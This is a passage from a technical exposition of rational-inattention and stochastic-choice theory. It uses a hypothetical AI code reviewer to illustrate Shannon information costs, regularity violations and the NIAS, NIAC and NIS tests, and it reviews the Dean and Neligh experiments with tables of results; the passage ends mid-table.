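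When 80% of changes are sound, the two peaks can't average out to the prior. To learn anything, the agent would sometimes have to hold a belief above 80%, where N curves downwards, so spreading its beliefs would lower the average of N. It therefore does best to learn nothing and accept every change. The same is true whenever the share of sound changes is at least 73.1%.

| Share of sound changes | Accepts sound changes | Rejects faulty changes | Overall accuracy | Constant in favour of accepting |
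|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0 |
| 60% | 87.3% | 51.8% | 73.1% | 0.927 |
| 70% | 97.4% | 16.4% | 73.1% | 2.630 |
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | no finite value |

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two agents when 60% or 70% of the changes are sound, since both are right 73.1% of the time. At 80%, about six in ten of the changes that the noisy-utility agent rejects are sound.

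The last column shows the constant an analyst would have to add for accepting to keep the noisy-utility model. At 60%, the log odds of accepting are 1.927 for a sound change and −0.073 for a faulty one. Both are 0.927 higher than at even odds, so a logit agent with an extra 0.927 for accepting reproduces the new data exactly. This constant is the logarithm of 0.716/0.284, the difference between the two options' log P(i) shifts. At 70% the analyst needs a different constant, 2.630, whereas the limited-information model predicts both constants from the λ that fits the even-odds data. At 80% no finite constant reproduces the data exactly, but a large one is hard to rule out in practice, because a constant of 12 would produce fewer than two rejections per 100,000 faulty changes.

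A response to the odds is evidence that the agent is unsure of the state, but the agent might still have no control over how much it learns. In signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, the agent receives a noisy reading of fixed quality and sets a threshold for acting on it. Suppose the noise is normal and the agent is right 73.1% of the time at even odds. When 60% of the changes are sound, it should accept 82.8% of the sound changes and reject 61.3% of the faulty ones. When 80% are sound, it should still reject 30.5% of the faulty changes, whereas the agent with a mutual information cost rejects none, so the size of the response matters as well as its direction.

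### The conditions that single out Shannon costs

The reviewer's two peaks illustrate a property that Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call *locally invariant posteriors*. Applying Bayes' rule to a table of choices gives a *revealed posterior* for each option, which is the probability of each state given that the agent chose that option. If the prior changes but is still a weighted average of the old revealed posteriors, the agent keeps those posteriors and only changes how often it reaches each one. At priors of both 50% and 60%, a change that the reviewer accepts is sound with probability 73.1%, and one that it rejects is sound with probability 26.9%.

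Among posterior-separable costs, the property holds (apart from a technical condition) when the cost of reaching a belief doesn't depend on the prior. Caplin and colleagues point out that it also holds in the drift-diffusion model from psychology, where an agent gathers evidence until its belief reaches one of two thresholds. A reviewer that starts at 60% needs less evidence to accept and more to reject. One that starts at 80% is already past the upper threshold, so it accepts without opening the file.

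*Invariant likelihood ratios* is a more exact condition that applies to Shannon costs, meaning costs proportional to mutual information. For any two options a and b that the agent sometimes chooses, and any state s,

(posterior of s after a) / (posterior of s after b) = exp(v(a, s)/λ) / exp(v(b, s)/λ).

In the code review, the ratio for the sound state is 0.731/0.269, or e. The right-hand side doesn't include the prior or the payoffs in other states. So one observed decision in which the agent learned something is enough to find λ, which then determines the ratios in every other problem.

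A companion condition covers options that the agent never chooses. For a reviewer that accepts every change when a share m of them are sound, the condition requires m/e + (1 − m)e to be at most 1. The sum is 1.308 when m is 60%, so accepting everything can't be optimal, and 0.838 when m is 80%, where accepting everything is optimal. It equals 1 when m is 73.1%, where the reviewer stops checking the changes.

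*Invariance under compression* applies to two states when each option has the same payoff in both. The agent must behave identically in the two states, however the prior divides the probability between them, and its choices must stay the same if the analyst merges them into one state with their combined probability. Caplin and colleagues prove that when the cost is posterior-separable and independent of the prior in the sense above, choices satisfy this condition if and only if the cost is Shannon's.

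Costs based on Tsallis entropy, which replaces the logarithm with a power, satisfy the first condition but not this one. Suppose the power is 2 and the faulty half of the code changes contains two equally common kinds of bug with the same payoffs. For the same choices, the faulty changes then add only half as much to the cost as they would if they were a single state, so splitting that state in two would generally change how the agent reviews. The published version, *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (2022), calls the corresponding condition "Only Payoffs Matter".

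The result depends on the class of information costs considered. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) studies a family called α-mutual information, which is not posterior-separable but satisfies invariance under compression for every positive α. A reviewer that treats two equivalent bugs alike may therefore have an information cost other than Shannon's.

It is also odd for software's review cost to depend on beliefs at all, since running the same tests takes the same computing time whatever the odds. Yet a review procedure that is right 73.1% of the time in both states has a mutual information of 0.111 at even odds and 0.041 when 90% of the changes are sound. Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022) show in *Experimental Cost of Information* that many belief-based costs are inconsistent with a model in which the agent incurs a cost for the experiment itself. In the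 code review, the difference is small. If every procedure keeps the cost it has at even odds, the agent accepts about 88% of the sound changes and rejects about 50% of the faulty ones when 60% of the changes are sound.

### What people do when the odds change

Dean and Neligh (2018) ran a close laboratory equivalent of this test in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. Each of 54 students saw screens of 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 47 or 53 were red, for $10 if right. They answered 50 questions at each of four priors, and they knew the prior each time. They could look for as long as they liked, so anyone willing to count could have been right every time.

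| Prior probability of 47 red balls | Correct when there were 47 | Correct when there were 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 71% |
| 60% | 88% | 62% |
| 75% | 90% | 60% |
| 85% | 91% | 49% |

As one state became more likely, the students got better at recognising it and worse at recognising the other, as people who are unsure of the state should. Agents with fixed values and fixed noise would have produced four identical rows.

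The averages mix people with very different costs of attention, so Dean and Neligh tested locally invariant posteriors person by person. They used each student's revealed posterior at even odds to predict who should stop looking at each new prior and always give the likelier answer. Of the students predicted to stop, 35% always gave the likelier answer at the 60% prior, 27% at 75% and 29% at 85%. Among those predicted to keep looking, 0%, 7% and 13% did. Students predicted to stop were therefore more likely to do so at each prior, but most of them still gave the less likely answer at least once. Dean and Neligh note that if some screens are easier to read than others, a student may give the unlikely answer when the evidence for it is plain, so these success rates are lower bounds.

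The other half of the prediction is that the posteriors of students who keep looking should not change. Dean and Neligh made six comparisons and found one difference significant at the 10% level. But the comparisons at the three new priors used only 28, 10 and 8 students, which weakens this support for the prediction. Dean and Neligh call the evidence mixed.

### States that are harder to tell apart

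The engineer can also keep the odds and payoffs fixed and change only how hard the states are to recognise. Suppose half of the faulty changes have a missing bracket and the other half have a rare timing error. Because the payoffs are the same for both, a limited-information agent with Shannon costs rejects 73.1% of each kind at even odds. A noisy-utility agent whose noise depends only on payoffs does the same. If the reviewer catches nearly all missing brackets but only half of timing errors, neither model fits the reviewer's choices.

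Both kinds of bug need to be in the same batch. If the engineer tested them separately, an analyst could make either model fit by using a lower λ, or less noise, for the easy batch. In a mixed batch, the analyst has to use one value for both kinds.

Such a result most likely means that the agent has limited information but its information cost isn't Shannon's. An agent that had recognised the timing error would have no obvious reason to reject it less reliably than a bracket error. But the agent might care less about timing errors than about bracket errors, whatever payoffs the engineer announced. A cleaner test would put the same bug in short and long files, which changes how hard the bug is to find without changing what it does.

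In another experiment, Dean and Neligh varied difficulty in this way with 23 students. The number of red balls was one of 8 to 20 equally likely values around 50 (with 20 values, it ranged from 41 to 60). Students earned $10 for correctly saying whether the number was in the lower or upper half of the range. Under Shannon costs, a student should do as well with 51 red balls as with 60, because the payoffs are the same. Accuracy instead rose by about 3.2 percentage points for each ball further from 50 (p < 0.001).

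Civelli, Deck and Tutino, in *Attention and Choices with Multiple States and Actions*, found only moderate support for invariance under compression in a different task. Their subjects had to pick the top-ranked of four items. In some problems the second-ranked item paid just as much, so an agent with Shannon costs would choose the two equally often. The subjects mostly avoided the low-paying items, as predicted, but chose the top-ranked item more often than predicted. Civelli and colleagues suggest that visual similarity between the states may partly explain their results.

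### Neighbourhood-based costs

Mutual information leaves out what economists call *perceptual distance*, the idea that similar states are harder to tell apart than dissimilar ones. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, trace this omission to a symmetry in mutual information, which makes any two equally likely states equally hard to distinguish. An agent with this information cost changes its behaviour abruptly where the payoffs jump, whereas in many perceptual experiments people's answers change smoothly as the stimulus crosses the threshold for a reward.

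Their alternative starts by grouping states into overlapping *neighbourhoods* of states that are hard to tell apart. The cost is the sum, over all neighbourhoods i, of

c(i) × (prior probability of i) × (mutual information between state and choice, given that the state is in i),

where c(i) is a constant that measures how hard it is to tell states apart within i. Hébert and Woodford derive this formula from assumptions about how costs and neighbourhoods are related. One is that singling out two states together costs less than singling out each separately if they share a neighbourhood, and exactly the same if they don't. Another is that merging states that belong to exactly the same neighbourhoods never raises the cost. The result still has locally invariant posteriors, but it generally violates invariance under compression.

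Suppose the code reviewer sees four equally likely kinds of change: clean code, sound code that looks odd, code with a subtle fault, and code that is plainly broken. Each kind shares a neighbourhood with the next, and c is 2 for all three neighbourhoods. Under its best plan, the reviewer judges 85.5% of the clean and plainly broken changes correctly, but only 70.9% of the two kinds in the middle. Accuracy is lower there because the reviewer has to switch from mostly accepting to mostly rejecting, and several small steps have a lower information cost than one large jump. If all four kinds belonged to a single neighbourhood, the information cost would be Shannon's and accuracy would be the same for each kind.

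Dean and Neligh fitted a version of this cost to their many-state data, with one neighbourhood for all states and a smaller one for each adjacent pair. They compared models by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. It was 485 with Shannon costs and 326 with neighbourhoods. When they fitted each student's data separately, a model with neighbourhoods fitted best for 73% of the students and the plain Shannon model for 17%.

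When Dean and Neligh added the data from their experiment on incentives, neighbourhoods did not help on their own, with scores of 1,690 and 1,689. The best model for the combined data, which scored 647, also replaced Shannon entropy with a more flexible function. The published *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023) reaches the same conclusion. Bloedel and colleagues relate their own cost for groups of similar states to the neighbourhood-based cost, and give conditions under which it produces the S-shaped accuracy curves typical of perceptual experiments.

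The neighbourhoods also make the limited-information theory harder to refute, since an analyst who draws them after seeing the errors can account for many patterns. Hébert and Woodford treat them as part of the environment, so the analyst should fix them in advance. An engineer could group bugs by how many files a reader has to open to find them. The formula then predicts that two kinds of bug with the same payoffs and the same neighbourhoods have the same detection rate, even if one is much rarer than the other. The engineer can test that prediction on a new batch of reviews.

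## Adding options to the menu

The engineer can also keep the odds and payoffs fixed and give the code reviewer another option. If the reviewer is a noisy-utility agent with fixed values and fixed noise, adding an option never makes it more likely to choose an existing one. Economists call this property *regularity*, or monotonicity. A limited-information agent can violate it, because the new option may give the agent a reason to learn something that then leads it to choose an old option.

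### What random utility implies

For a given state, we can treat the shocks to all the options, including the new one, as drawn before the agent sees the menu. If accepting has the highest total on the longer menu, it still has the highest total when the new option is removed. So every draw that leads the agent to accept on the longer menu also leads it to accept on the shorter one, and adding the option can't raise the probability of accepting.

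This proof holds for any distribution of shocks, as long as that distribution and the values stay the same when the menu changes. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) describes a random utility agent as one that draws a "choice type" from a fixed distribution and then chooses as that type would. The types can also be different people, so the choices of a population with varied tastes must satisfy regularity too.

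Random utility implies more than regularity once there are four options. Suppose an agent chooses a over b half the time. Adding only c or only d leaves the probability of choosing a at one half, but adding both lowers it to one quarter. These probabilities satisfy regularity. But in a random utility model, adding c leaves the probability of a unchanged only if c practically never beats a when a beats b. The same is true of d, so adding both can't lower the probability of a either.

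The *Block-Marschak conditions* detect such cases. For an option a in a menu A, they sum the probabilities of choosing a from each menu B that includes all of A, with a plus sign if B has an even number of extra options and a minus sign if it has an odd number. In a random utility model, this sum is the probability that a beats everything else in A and loses to everything outside it, so it can't be negative. In the example, where A contains only a and b, the sum is ½ − ½ − ½ + ¼, or −¼. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) restates the classic theorem that choices fit some random utility model exactly when none of these sums is negative.

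The full test needs data from every possible menu, or 1,023 menus for ten options. McFadden and Richter's conditions also work when some menus are missing, but *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) points out that they involve infinitely many inequalities, some of them redundant. Regularity is a weaker test, but it needs only two menus.

### A new option that makes learning worthwhile

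Matějka and McKay built an example with two states and three options, and its payoffs suit the code reviewer. Suppose the reviewer can accept a change or pass it to a human, and the engineer then adds the option of raising a security alert.

| Option | Payoff if faulty | Payoff if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 1 |
| Pass to a human | ½ | ½ |
| Raise an alert | 1 | −1 |

In the original example, the third option has utility Y in one state and −Y in the other, and Matějka and McKay prove that regularity fails for some Y and some prior. With a mutual information cost and λ = 1, regularity already fails when Y is 1 and 70% of the changes are faulty.

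With the two-option menu, the reviewer earns ½ by passing everything to a human, and knowing the state perfectly would raise that only to 0.65. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2018) gives a condition that holds in any menu for an option the agent never chooses. The option's exp(v/λ), divided by the denominator of the modified logit formula, must average at most 1 over the prior. For accepting, the average is 0.7e^(−½) + 0.3e^(½), or 0.919, so the reviewer never accepts and passes every change to a human without opening the file.

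If the reviewer learns nothing, the alert earns only 0.4 on average, which is still less than ½. But a reviewer that knew the state could now earn 1 every time. The reviewer's best plan is to read each change to some extent, raise an alert on 63.5% of them and accept the other 36.5%. This earns 0.763 on average at an information cost of 0.186, which leaves 0.577. The reviewer never passes a change to a human, because the average for that option is now 0.955.

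| | Accepts sound changes | Accepts faulty changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited information, without the alert | 0% | 0% |
| Limited information, with the alert | 80.9% | 17.5% |
| Logit noise, without the alert | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Logit noise, with the alert | 57.4% | 18.6% |

The payoff from accepting is unchanged. The limited-information reviewer now reads changes to decide about the alert, and it accepts some that look sound. Because its reading is imperfect, it also accepts more faulty changes. Matějka and McKay prove that, in their example, the old option becomes more likely to be chosen in every state, including those where its payoff is low.

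### Duplicate options

Gérard Debreu's 1960 criticism of logit concerns adding an option that duplicates an existing one. A traveller takes a red bus half the time and a train half the time. A blue bus then joins the menu, and the traveller doesn't care about colour. Logit keeps the odds between the red bus and the train at one to one, so each of the three options gets a third, and the train's share falls from a half to a third even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour.

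Matějka and McKay show that, by contrast, a limited-information traveller with Shannon costs still takes the train half the time if they know that the two buses are always equally fast. The traveller can split the other half between the buses in any proportion, or ignore one bus entirely.

Adding a bus that is similar but not identical to the first does change how often the traveller takes the train. Suppose the train is worth ½ for certain, each bus is equally likely to be fast and worth 1 or slow and worth 0, and λ is 0.4. If the buses' speeds are independent, adding the blue bus cuts the train's share from 50% to 15%. If their correlation is below about −0.31, the traveller puts all its attention into choosing between the buses and never takes the train, even though both buses are slow 17% of the time at that correlation.

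An engineer could give the code reviewer a second accept button and see whether it accepts more often. If it doesn't, its noise probably isn't logit. It could still be a noisy-utility agent, though, because a nested logit model with both buttons in one nest and ζ close to 0 also treats them almost as a single option.

### Why a theorem about one menu still holds

Regularity can also fail under the generalised entropy costs of Fosgerau and colleagues, whose theorem matches each limited-information agent with a noisy-utility agent. Their example has three equally likely states. The last two columns give each option's unconditional choice probability under Shannon costs, before and after option 4 is added to the menu.

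| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Without option 4 | With option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 71% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 29% | 51% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | | 49% |

Option 3 is risky on its own because it yields only 1 in state 2. Option 4 yields the most in that state, so the two complement each other and the agent drops option 1. With a nested logit cost, option 3 gains even more, rising from 29% to 57%.

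This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof of regularity requires fixed values and the shift log P(i) changes with the menu. When option 4 is added, the shift for option 3 rises from −1.25 to −0.68. The shift for option 1 falls from −0.34 to minus infinity, which is how the matching model represents an option the agent never chooses.

The failure can occur even when every option has a positive probability, although Fosgerau and colleagues link it to options with zero probability. If option 4 pays 3.5 instead of 4 in state 2, the agent chooses options 1, 3 and 4 about 32%, 39% and 28% of the time. Option 3's probability still rises, even though no option's probability falls to zero.

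### Dean and Neligh's menu experiment

Dean and Neligh turned Matějka and McKay's example into a laboratory task, using the same kind of screen as in their test of changing odds. The 28 students saw either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal odds. Each point they earned added one percentage point to their chance of winning $20. Option a always paid 50 points. Option b paid a little more than a when 51 balls were red and less when 49 were. Every student answered 75 questions with only these two options and 75 with an added option c, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51.

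Without c, students had little reason to count. A student who always knew the state would have averaged at most 52.5 points, against 50 for choosing a without counting. With c on the menu, a student who always knew the state would have averaged 76 or 77.5 points, depending on b's payoffs, while one who learned nothing could still expect only 50. Dean and Neligh assigned seven students to each of four versions of b.

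| Payoff of b (49 red, 51 red) | Chose b with 51 red: without c, with c | Chose b with 49 red: without c, with c |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 55 | 50.6%, 59.8% | 2.9%, 6.8% |
| 40, 52 | 21.1%, 63.1% | 5.7%, 14.7% |
| 30, 55 | 21.4%, 46.6% | 9.5%, 5.0% |
| 30, 52 | 19.9%, 51.7% | 1.1%, 0.8% |
| All students | 28.3%, 55.6% | 4.8%, 6.6% |

When 51 balls were red, adding c nearly doubled b's share of choices (p < 0.01). The rise was significant at the 10% level in three of the four versions. When 49 were red, the overall change was small and could easily have been chance (p = 0.52). Individually, 39% of the students broke regularity by a statistically significant margin.

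The sample is small, but pooling the students' choices can't have produced the violation, because a mixture of random utility agents still satisfies regularity. The result also counts against signal detection theory, in which the quality of the evidence is fixed. With the same evidence as before, a student might switch from b to c, but would have no reason to switch from a to b.

### Other ways to break regularity

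The students' choices rule out fixed values with fixed noise, but they don't prove that c made the students learn more. Regularity had failed in human choices long before anyone tested costly learning. The first evidence was the *attraction effect*, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982. When they added a product clearly worse than an existing one, people chose that existing one more often. Researchers have since measured similar effects in language models.

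An agent could also break regularity through the way it narrows down a menu. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) studies an agent that makes a shortlist and then picks from it with a logit rule. If a new option pushes a rival off the shortlist, the agent can choose the remaining options more often even though it has learned nothing about them. *The generalized stochastic preference choice model* (2018) instead lets some consumers pick something other than their favourite. Its model, with only four types of consumer, perfectly fits a set of choices between Emerson and Panasonic products that breaks regularity.

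*A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2020) presents the most general rival model. The agent has a fixed ranking of the options but notices only some of them, and it picks the best of those. The set it notices is random, with one restriction called *monotonic attention*. When an option is removed from the menu, the probability that the agent notices exactly a given set without that option never falls. Many earlier models of limited consideration satisfy this restriction.

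In one of their examples, the agent prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. When only *a* and *b* are available, it notices both half the time and only *b* otherwise, so it chooses *a* half the time. When *c* is added, it notices all three with probability 2/3 and misses *a* otherwise, so it chooses *a* 2/3 of the time. The increase comes from the agent overlooking *a* less often on the longer menu, not from any uncertainty about *a*.

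Cattaneo and colleagues also prove that if adding an option makes the agent more likely to choose an old one, the agent must prefer the old option to the new one. The additional choices of the old option can only come from occasions when the agent noticed both and chose the old one. This inference can fail under costly learning. For example, the code reviewer accepts more faulty changes once it can raise alerts, even though raising an alert on a faulty change has utility 1 and accepting it has utility 0.

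### Evidence for limited consideration

In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) tested limited consideration with 12,297 choices by 2,135 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They offered every possible menu from a set of lotteries, always with a default option that was worse than the rest. People had to solve a small puzzle, set at one of three levels of difficulty, to understand the lotteries.

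Aguiar and colleagues rejected random utility when they pooled the three levels, but they couldn't reject a *logit attention* model. In this model, each possible set of noticed options has a weight, and the probability that the agent notices a set is its weight divided by the total weight of the sets the menu allows. The model let people differ in their preferences but kept those preferences the same at all three levels. Aguiar and colleagues estimated that up to 24% of people chose badly because they overlooked something when the puzzle was hard, compared with 4% when it was easy. In the later article, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2023) also rejected random utility but not logit attention.

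The attraction effect appeared only at the middle level of difficulty. Costly learning could produce a similar pattern, since a new option is most likely to prompt someone to learn when the effort is neither trivial nor prohibitive. But Aguiar and colleagues compared random utility only with models of limited consideration, so their results can't show whether costly learning would have fit the data as well.

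### What would point to costly learning

The states in which an old option gains can help show why it gains. If adding c had drawn the students' attention to b without their learning the number of red balls, they would have chosen b more often in both states. They chose it much more often only when it was the best option. If learning is costly, the gain should be concentrated in states where the old option is best, though with Shannon costs it can also gain somewhat in other states.

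This pattern still doesn't rule out a random attention agent that knows the state. Suppose the agent notices b 28% of the time without c and 56% of the time with it, and notices only b about 5% of the time on either menu. If 51 balls are red, it takes b whenever it notices it, but if 49 are red, it takes b only when it notices nothing else. It would then choose b about as often as the students did on average. If adding c had clearly made b more common with 49 red balls, where c pays more, that would have been evidence against this agent, but the students' increase there was too small to tell either way.

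The engineer can separate the explanations better by changing the new option's payoffs. In the code review, the alert has an average payoff of 0.4. The engineer could replace it with an option whose payoff is 0.4 whether the change is sound or faulty, and tell the reviewer so. The menu would be just as long, but the new option would always be worse than passing the change to a human and would give the reviewer no reason to read the code. If the reviewer's errors come from costly learning, it should go back to accepting nothing. If it still accepts more changes than it did on the two-option menu, the extra acceptances are more likely an attention or decoy effect. In both versions, the engineer should also tell the reviewer that 70% of changes are still faulty, because it might otherwise take a new alert button as a sign that faults have become more common.

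## Tests that use known payoffs

Many of the predictions so far depend on a particular information cost, usually mutual information. The engineer can't observe the code reviewer's cost and has little reason to expect it to take exactly that form. But the engineer chooses the payoffs and the odds, and can use them with state-dependent choice data to test for limited information without assuming any cost function.

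### Revealed posteriors and NIAS

Write μ(s) for the prior probability of state s and, as before, p(i, s) for the probability of choosing option i in that state. The revealed posterior of option i is then

r(s | i) = μ(s)p(i, s) divided by the sum of μ(t)p(i, t) over all states t.

If the agent always has the same belief when it chooses i, the revealed posterior is that belief. If several signals lead it to choose i, the revealed posterior is the average of the resulting beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs.

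*No Improving Action Switches*, or NIAS, requires each chosen option to be the best one at its own revealed posterior. For every option i that the agent sometimes chooses, and every other option j on the menu,

sum over s of r(s | i)v(i, s) ≥ sum over s of r(s | i)v(j, s).

In other words, the agent couldn't do better by taking j every time it now takes i. *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin 2011) introduced the condition. The published version (Caplin and Martin 2015) shows that choices satisfy it exactly when they could come from an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then picks the best option, whatever it has learned. Such an agent's choices satisfy the condition because expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, so an option that is best at each of several beliefs is also best at their average. Conversely, if the condition holds, an agent whose beliefs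 were exactly the revealed posteriors would be willing to make the observed choices.

One of the 2011 examples shows how choices can fail the test. Someone chooses between two buttons. Four times in five, the first button gives the first prize and the second button gives the second, and otherwise the prizes are swapped. She presses each button half the time, whichever way the prizes are arranged, so the revealed posterior for the usual arrangement is still 80% after either press. She should therefore always press the button that usually gives the prize she prefers. Limited information can't explain why she presses both unless she doesn't care which prize she gets.

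### NIAC and the theorem on costly learning

NIAS applies to one decision problem at a time, while a second condition compares several problems with the same prior. Let G(A, B) be the payoff the agent could get in problem A with what it learned in problem B. To calculate it, the analyst takes each revealed posterior from B, finds the best option in A at that posterior, and averages the resulting payoffs, weighted by how often each posterior occurs.

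*No Improving Attention Cycles*, or NIAC, requires that for any cycle of problems A(1), A(2), …, A(n), with A(n + 1) = A(1),

sum over k of G(A(k), A(k)) ≥ sum over k of G(A(k), A(k + 1)).

The agent's total payoff, before any information costs, must not rise when the problems exchange what was learned in them.

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) gives an example that fits the code review. A change is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Accepting a sound change pays 10 in both problems, while rejecting a faulty one pays 20 in problem A and 10 in problem B. The reviewer is right two-thirds of the time in A and three-quarters in B.

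| | Learning from A | Learning from B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in problem A | 10.00 | 11.25 |
| Payoff in problem B | 6.67 | 7.50 |

The reviewer earns 10 in A and 7.5 in B, a total of 17.5. It could earn 11.25 in A and 6.67 in B, a total of 17.92, by using in each what it learned in the other. No information cost can explain this, because if the better reading was worth its cost in B, it was worth even more in A.

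Caplin and Dean proved that choices satisfy both NIAS and NIAC exactly when some cost function makes them optimal, meaning that in every problem the agent maximises its expected payoff minus the cost of what it learns. Such an agent satisfies NIAC because what it learns in each problem must do at least as well there, net of cost, as what it learns in the next problem would. When the analyst adds these inequalities around the cycle, every cost appears once on each side and cancels. The analyst sees only revealed posteriors, which may be coarser than what the agent knew. The argument still holds because the coarser information yields the same payoff in its own problem and, by Blackwell's theorem, can't yield more than the full information in another.

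To prove the converse, Caplin and Dean use a result by Koopmans and Beckmann about assigning plants to locations. NIAC means that the observed assignment of learning to problems has the highest total payoff. The result then implies that each observed way of learning can be given a price so that, in every problem, the learning the agent used has the highest payoff minus price. These prices can serve as the information costs, and any way of learning that the agent never used can have a prohibitive cost.

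The same inequalities bound the unknown cost. Suppose the code reviewer is right 73.1% of the time when a correct decision pays 1 and 88.1% when it pays 2. The extra 15 percentage points of accuracy must have cost at least 0.150, or the reviewer would have acquired them at the lower payoff, and at most 0.300, or it wouldn't have acquired them at the higher one. With a mutual information cost and λ = 1, the actual cost is 0.217.

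Caplin and Dean prove that the theorem also covers agents that learn in stages, such as a reviewer that decides after each file whether to open another. Requiring better information to cost at least as much as worse information, or learning nothing to be free, doesn't change the test, because any choices that satisfy the two conditions also fit a cost function with both properties. But the theorem assumes that the agent subtracts the cost from its payoff. It also allows a different cost function at every prior, so the analyst can't use NIAC to compare reviews at 50% with reviews at 80%.

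### Dean and Neligh's incentive experiment

Dean and Neligh tested both conditions by changing the stakes. They showed 52 students the same screens as in their menu experiment and asked whether 49 or 51 balls were red. A correct answer added 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points to the chance of winning $40, and the students answered 50 questions at each level. Paying in chances of a prize lets the analyst know the payoffs, because under expected utility theory twice the chance of winning is worth exactly twice as much, which may not be true of twice the money.

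With two equally likely states and equal rewards, NIAS requires a student to give each answer at least as often when it is right as when it is wrong, and NIAC requires that accuracy never fall as the reward rises. On average, the students were right 67%, 71%, 72% and 75% of the time at the four reward levels, so the pooled data satisfy both conditions. In the 2018 draft, 81% of the students showed no statistically significant violation of either condition, 17% violated only NIAC and 2% violated only NIAS. Dean repeats these figures in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (2022). In the abstract of their 2023 article, Dean and Neligh conclude that people adjust their attention to incentives in line with rational inattention.

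The 81% is weaker support than it may seem. A student counted as violating a condition only if the violation was too large to be chance, and with 50 answers per level, small violations could go unnoticed. Dean and Neligh also call the setting undemanding. Someone who was right 60% of the time at every level would have passed, as would someone who was always right.

The size of the change in accuracy is more informative. With a mutual information cost, the log odds of a correct answer rise in proportion to the reward, so a student who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should be right more than 99% of the time for 40. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons between pairs of reward levels for individual students. In 66, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the model predicts, and in 8, significantly faster. These results also count against a logit noisy-utility model with fixed noise,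 because its log odds rise in proportion to the reward too.

### NIS and fixed capacity

In a *fixed-capacity* model, the agent has the same set of ways to learn in every problem and uses whichever gives the highest payoff. There is no information cost to weigh against that payoff. Examples include Sims's original limit on mutual information, signal detection theory, where the set contains only one way to learn, and *efficient coding* models, which limit the maximum information that the agent's perception could carry under any prior.

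Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, derived a test for all such models, called *No Improving Switches*, or NIS. For every pair of problems A and B,

the payoff the agent actually gets in A ≥ G(A, B).

When the pair is the same problem twice, NIS is equivalent to NIAS. Adding the inequalities around a cycle gives NIAC, so choices that satisfy NIS also satisfy NIAS and NIAC. The reverse isn't true, because NIAC allows an exchange that produces a gain in one problem if it causes a larger loss elsewhere, and NIS doesn't.

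Caplin and colleagues prove that NIS holds exactly when some fixed set of ways to learn can explain the choices. If the set is fixed, the agent could have learned in A the way it did in B, so doing that can't be an improvement. Conversely, if the data satisfy NIS, the analyst can take the observed patterns of learning as the whole set, and each is then the best one available in its own problem.

Their worked example uses Dean and Neligh's data for 5 and 40 points. The entries are shares of all answers at each reward level.

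| | 5 points: 49 red | 5 points: 51 red | 40 points: 49 red | 40 points: 51 red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered 49 | 37% | 20% | 38% | 17% |
| Answered 51 | 13% | 30% | 12% | 33% |

In the 5-point problem, the students earned 3.34 points on average (calculated from unrounded shares). They would have earned 3.55 if they had read the screens as well as they did in the 40-point problem. Students with fixed capacity could have read the screens equally well in both problems, so the missed gain of 0.21 points violates NIS. The data don't violate NIAC, because reading the screens only as well in the 40-point problem as in the 5-point problem would have lowered the average payoff there by 1.6 points, more than the 0.21 gained.

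Caplin and colleagues also applied NIS to other experiments that varied the reward for a correct answer. In one, people judged whether a screen of 24 polygons contained more heptagons or nonagons. In another, by Dewan and Neligh, 81 people counted dots and estimated angles. For each task, the table compares what people earned on average at the lowest reward level with what they would have earned there by using their learning from the highest level.

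| Task | Actual payoff at the lowest level | With learning from the highest level | p-value for NIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 or 51 red balls | 3.34 | 3.77 | below 0.01 |
| Three or four correct equations out of seven | 4.13 | 4.21 | 0.38 |
| More heptagons or nonagons | 0.63 | 0.68 | below 0.01 |
| 38 to 42 dots | 6.18 | 9.25 | below 0.01 |
| Angle of 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees | 5.84 | 5.74 | 0.54 |

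These tests pool people's answers, but pooling can't explain the rejections of NIS. In these tasks, NIS requires accuracy to be the same at every reward level, and if each person's accuracy were constant, the average would be too. In the polygon task, the pooled data also narrowly violate NIAC because accuracy was slightly lower for 32 points than for 16, but that drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

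Only the equation and angle tasks produced no clear rejection. In the equation task, people were already right more than 80% of the time for the smallest reward, which left little room for improvement, and there were only two reward levels to compare. In the angle task, people had plenty of room to improve but didn't. NIS was not rejected at either prize size, with p-values of 0.53 for $10 and 0.86 for $20. Looking longer at an angle may not help much, whereas a person can count dots again to make sure. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people reached their limit even for small rewards, or that doing better would have taken more effort than any of the rewards justified. The first explanation is fixed capacity and the second is costly learning, and both fit the angle data equally well.

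### Why a response to stakes doesn't rule out noisy utility

Caplin and colleagues interpret violations of NIS as evidence that incentives affect attention. That follows if all errors come from imperfect learning. A noisy-utility agent violates NIS too, even though it knows the state at every reward level. For the code reviewer, the accuracies calculated earlier give these results:

| Agent | Accuracy at payoff 1 | Accuracy at payoff 2 | NIAS | NIAC | NIS |
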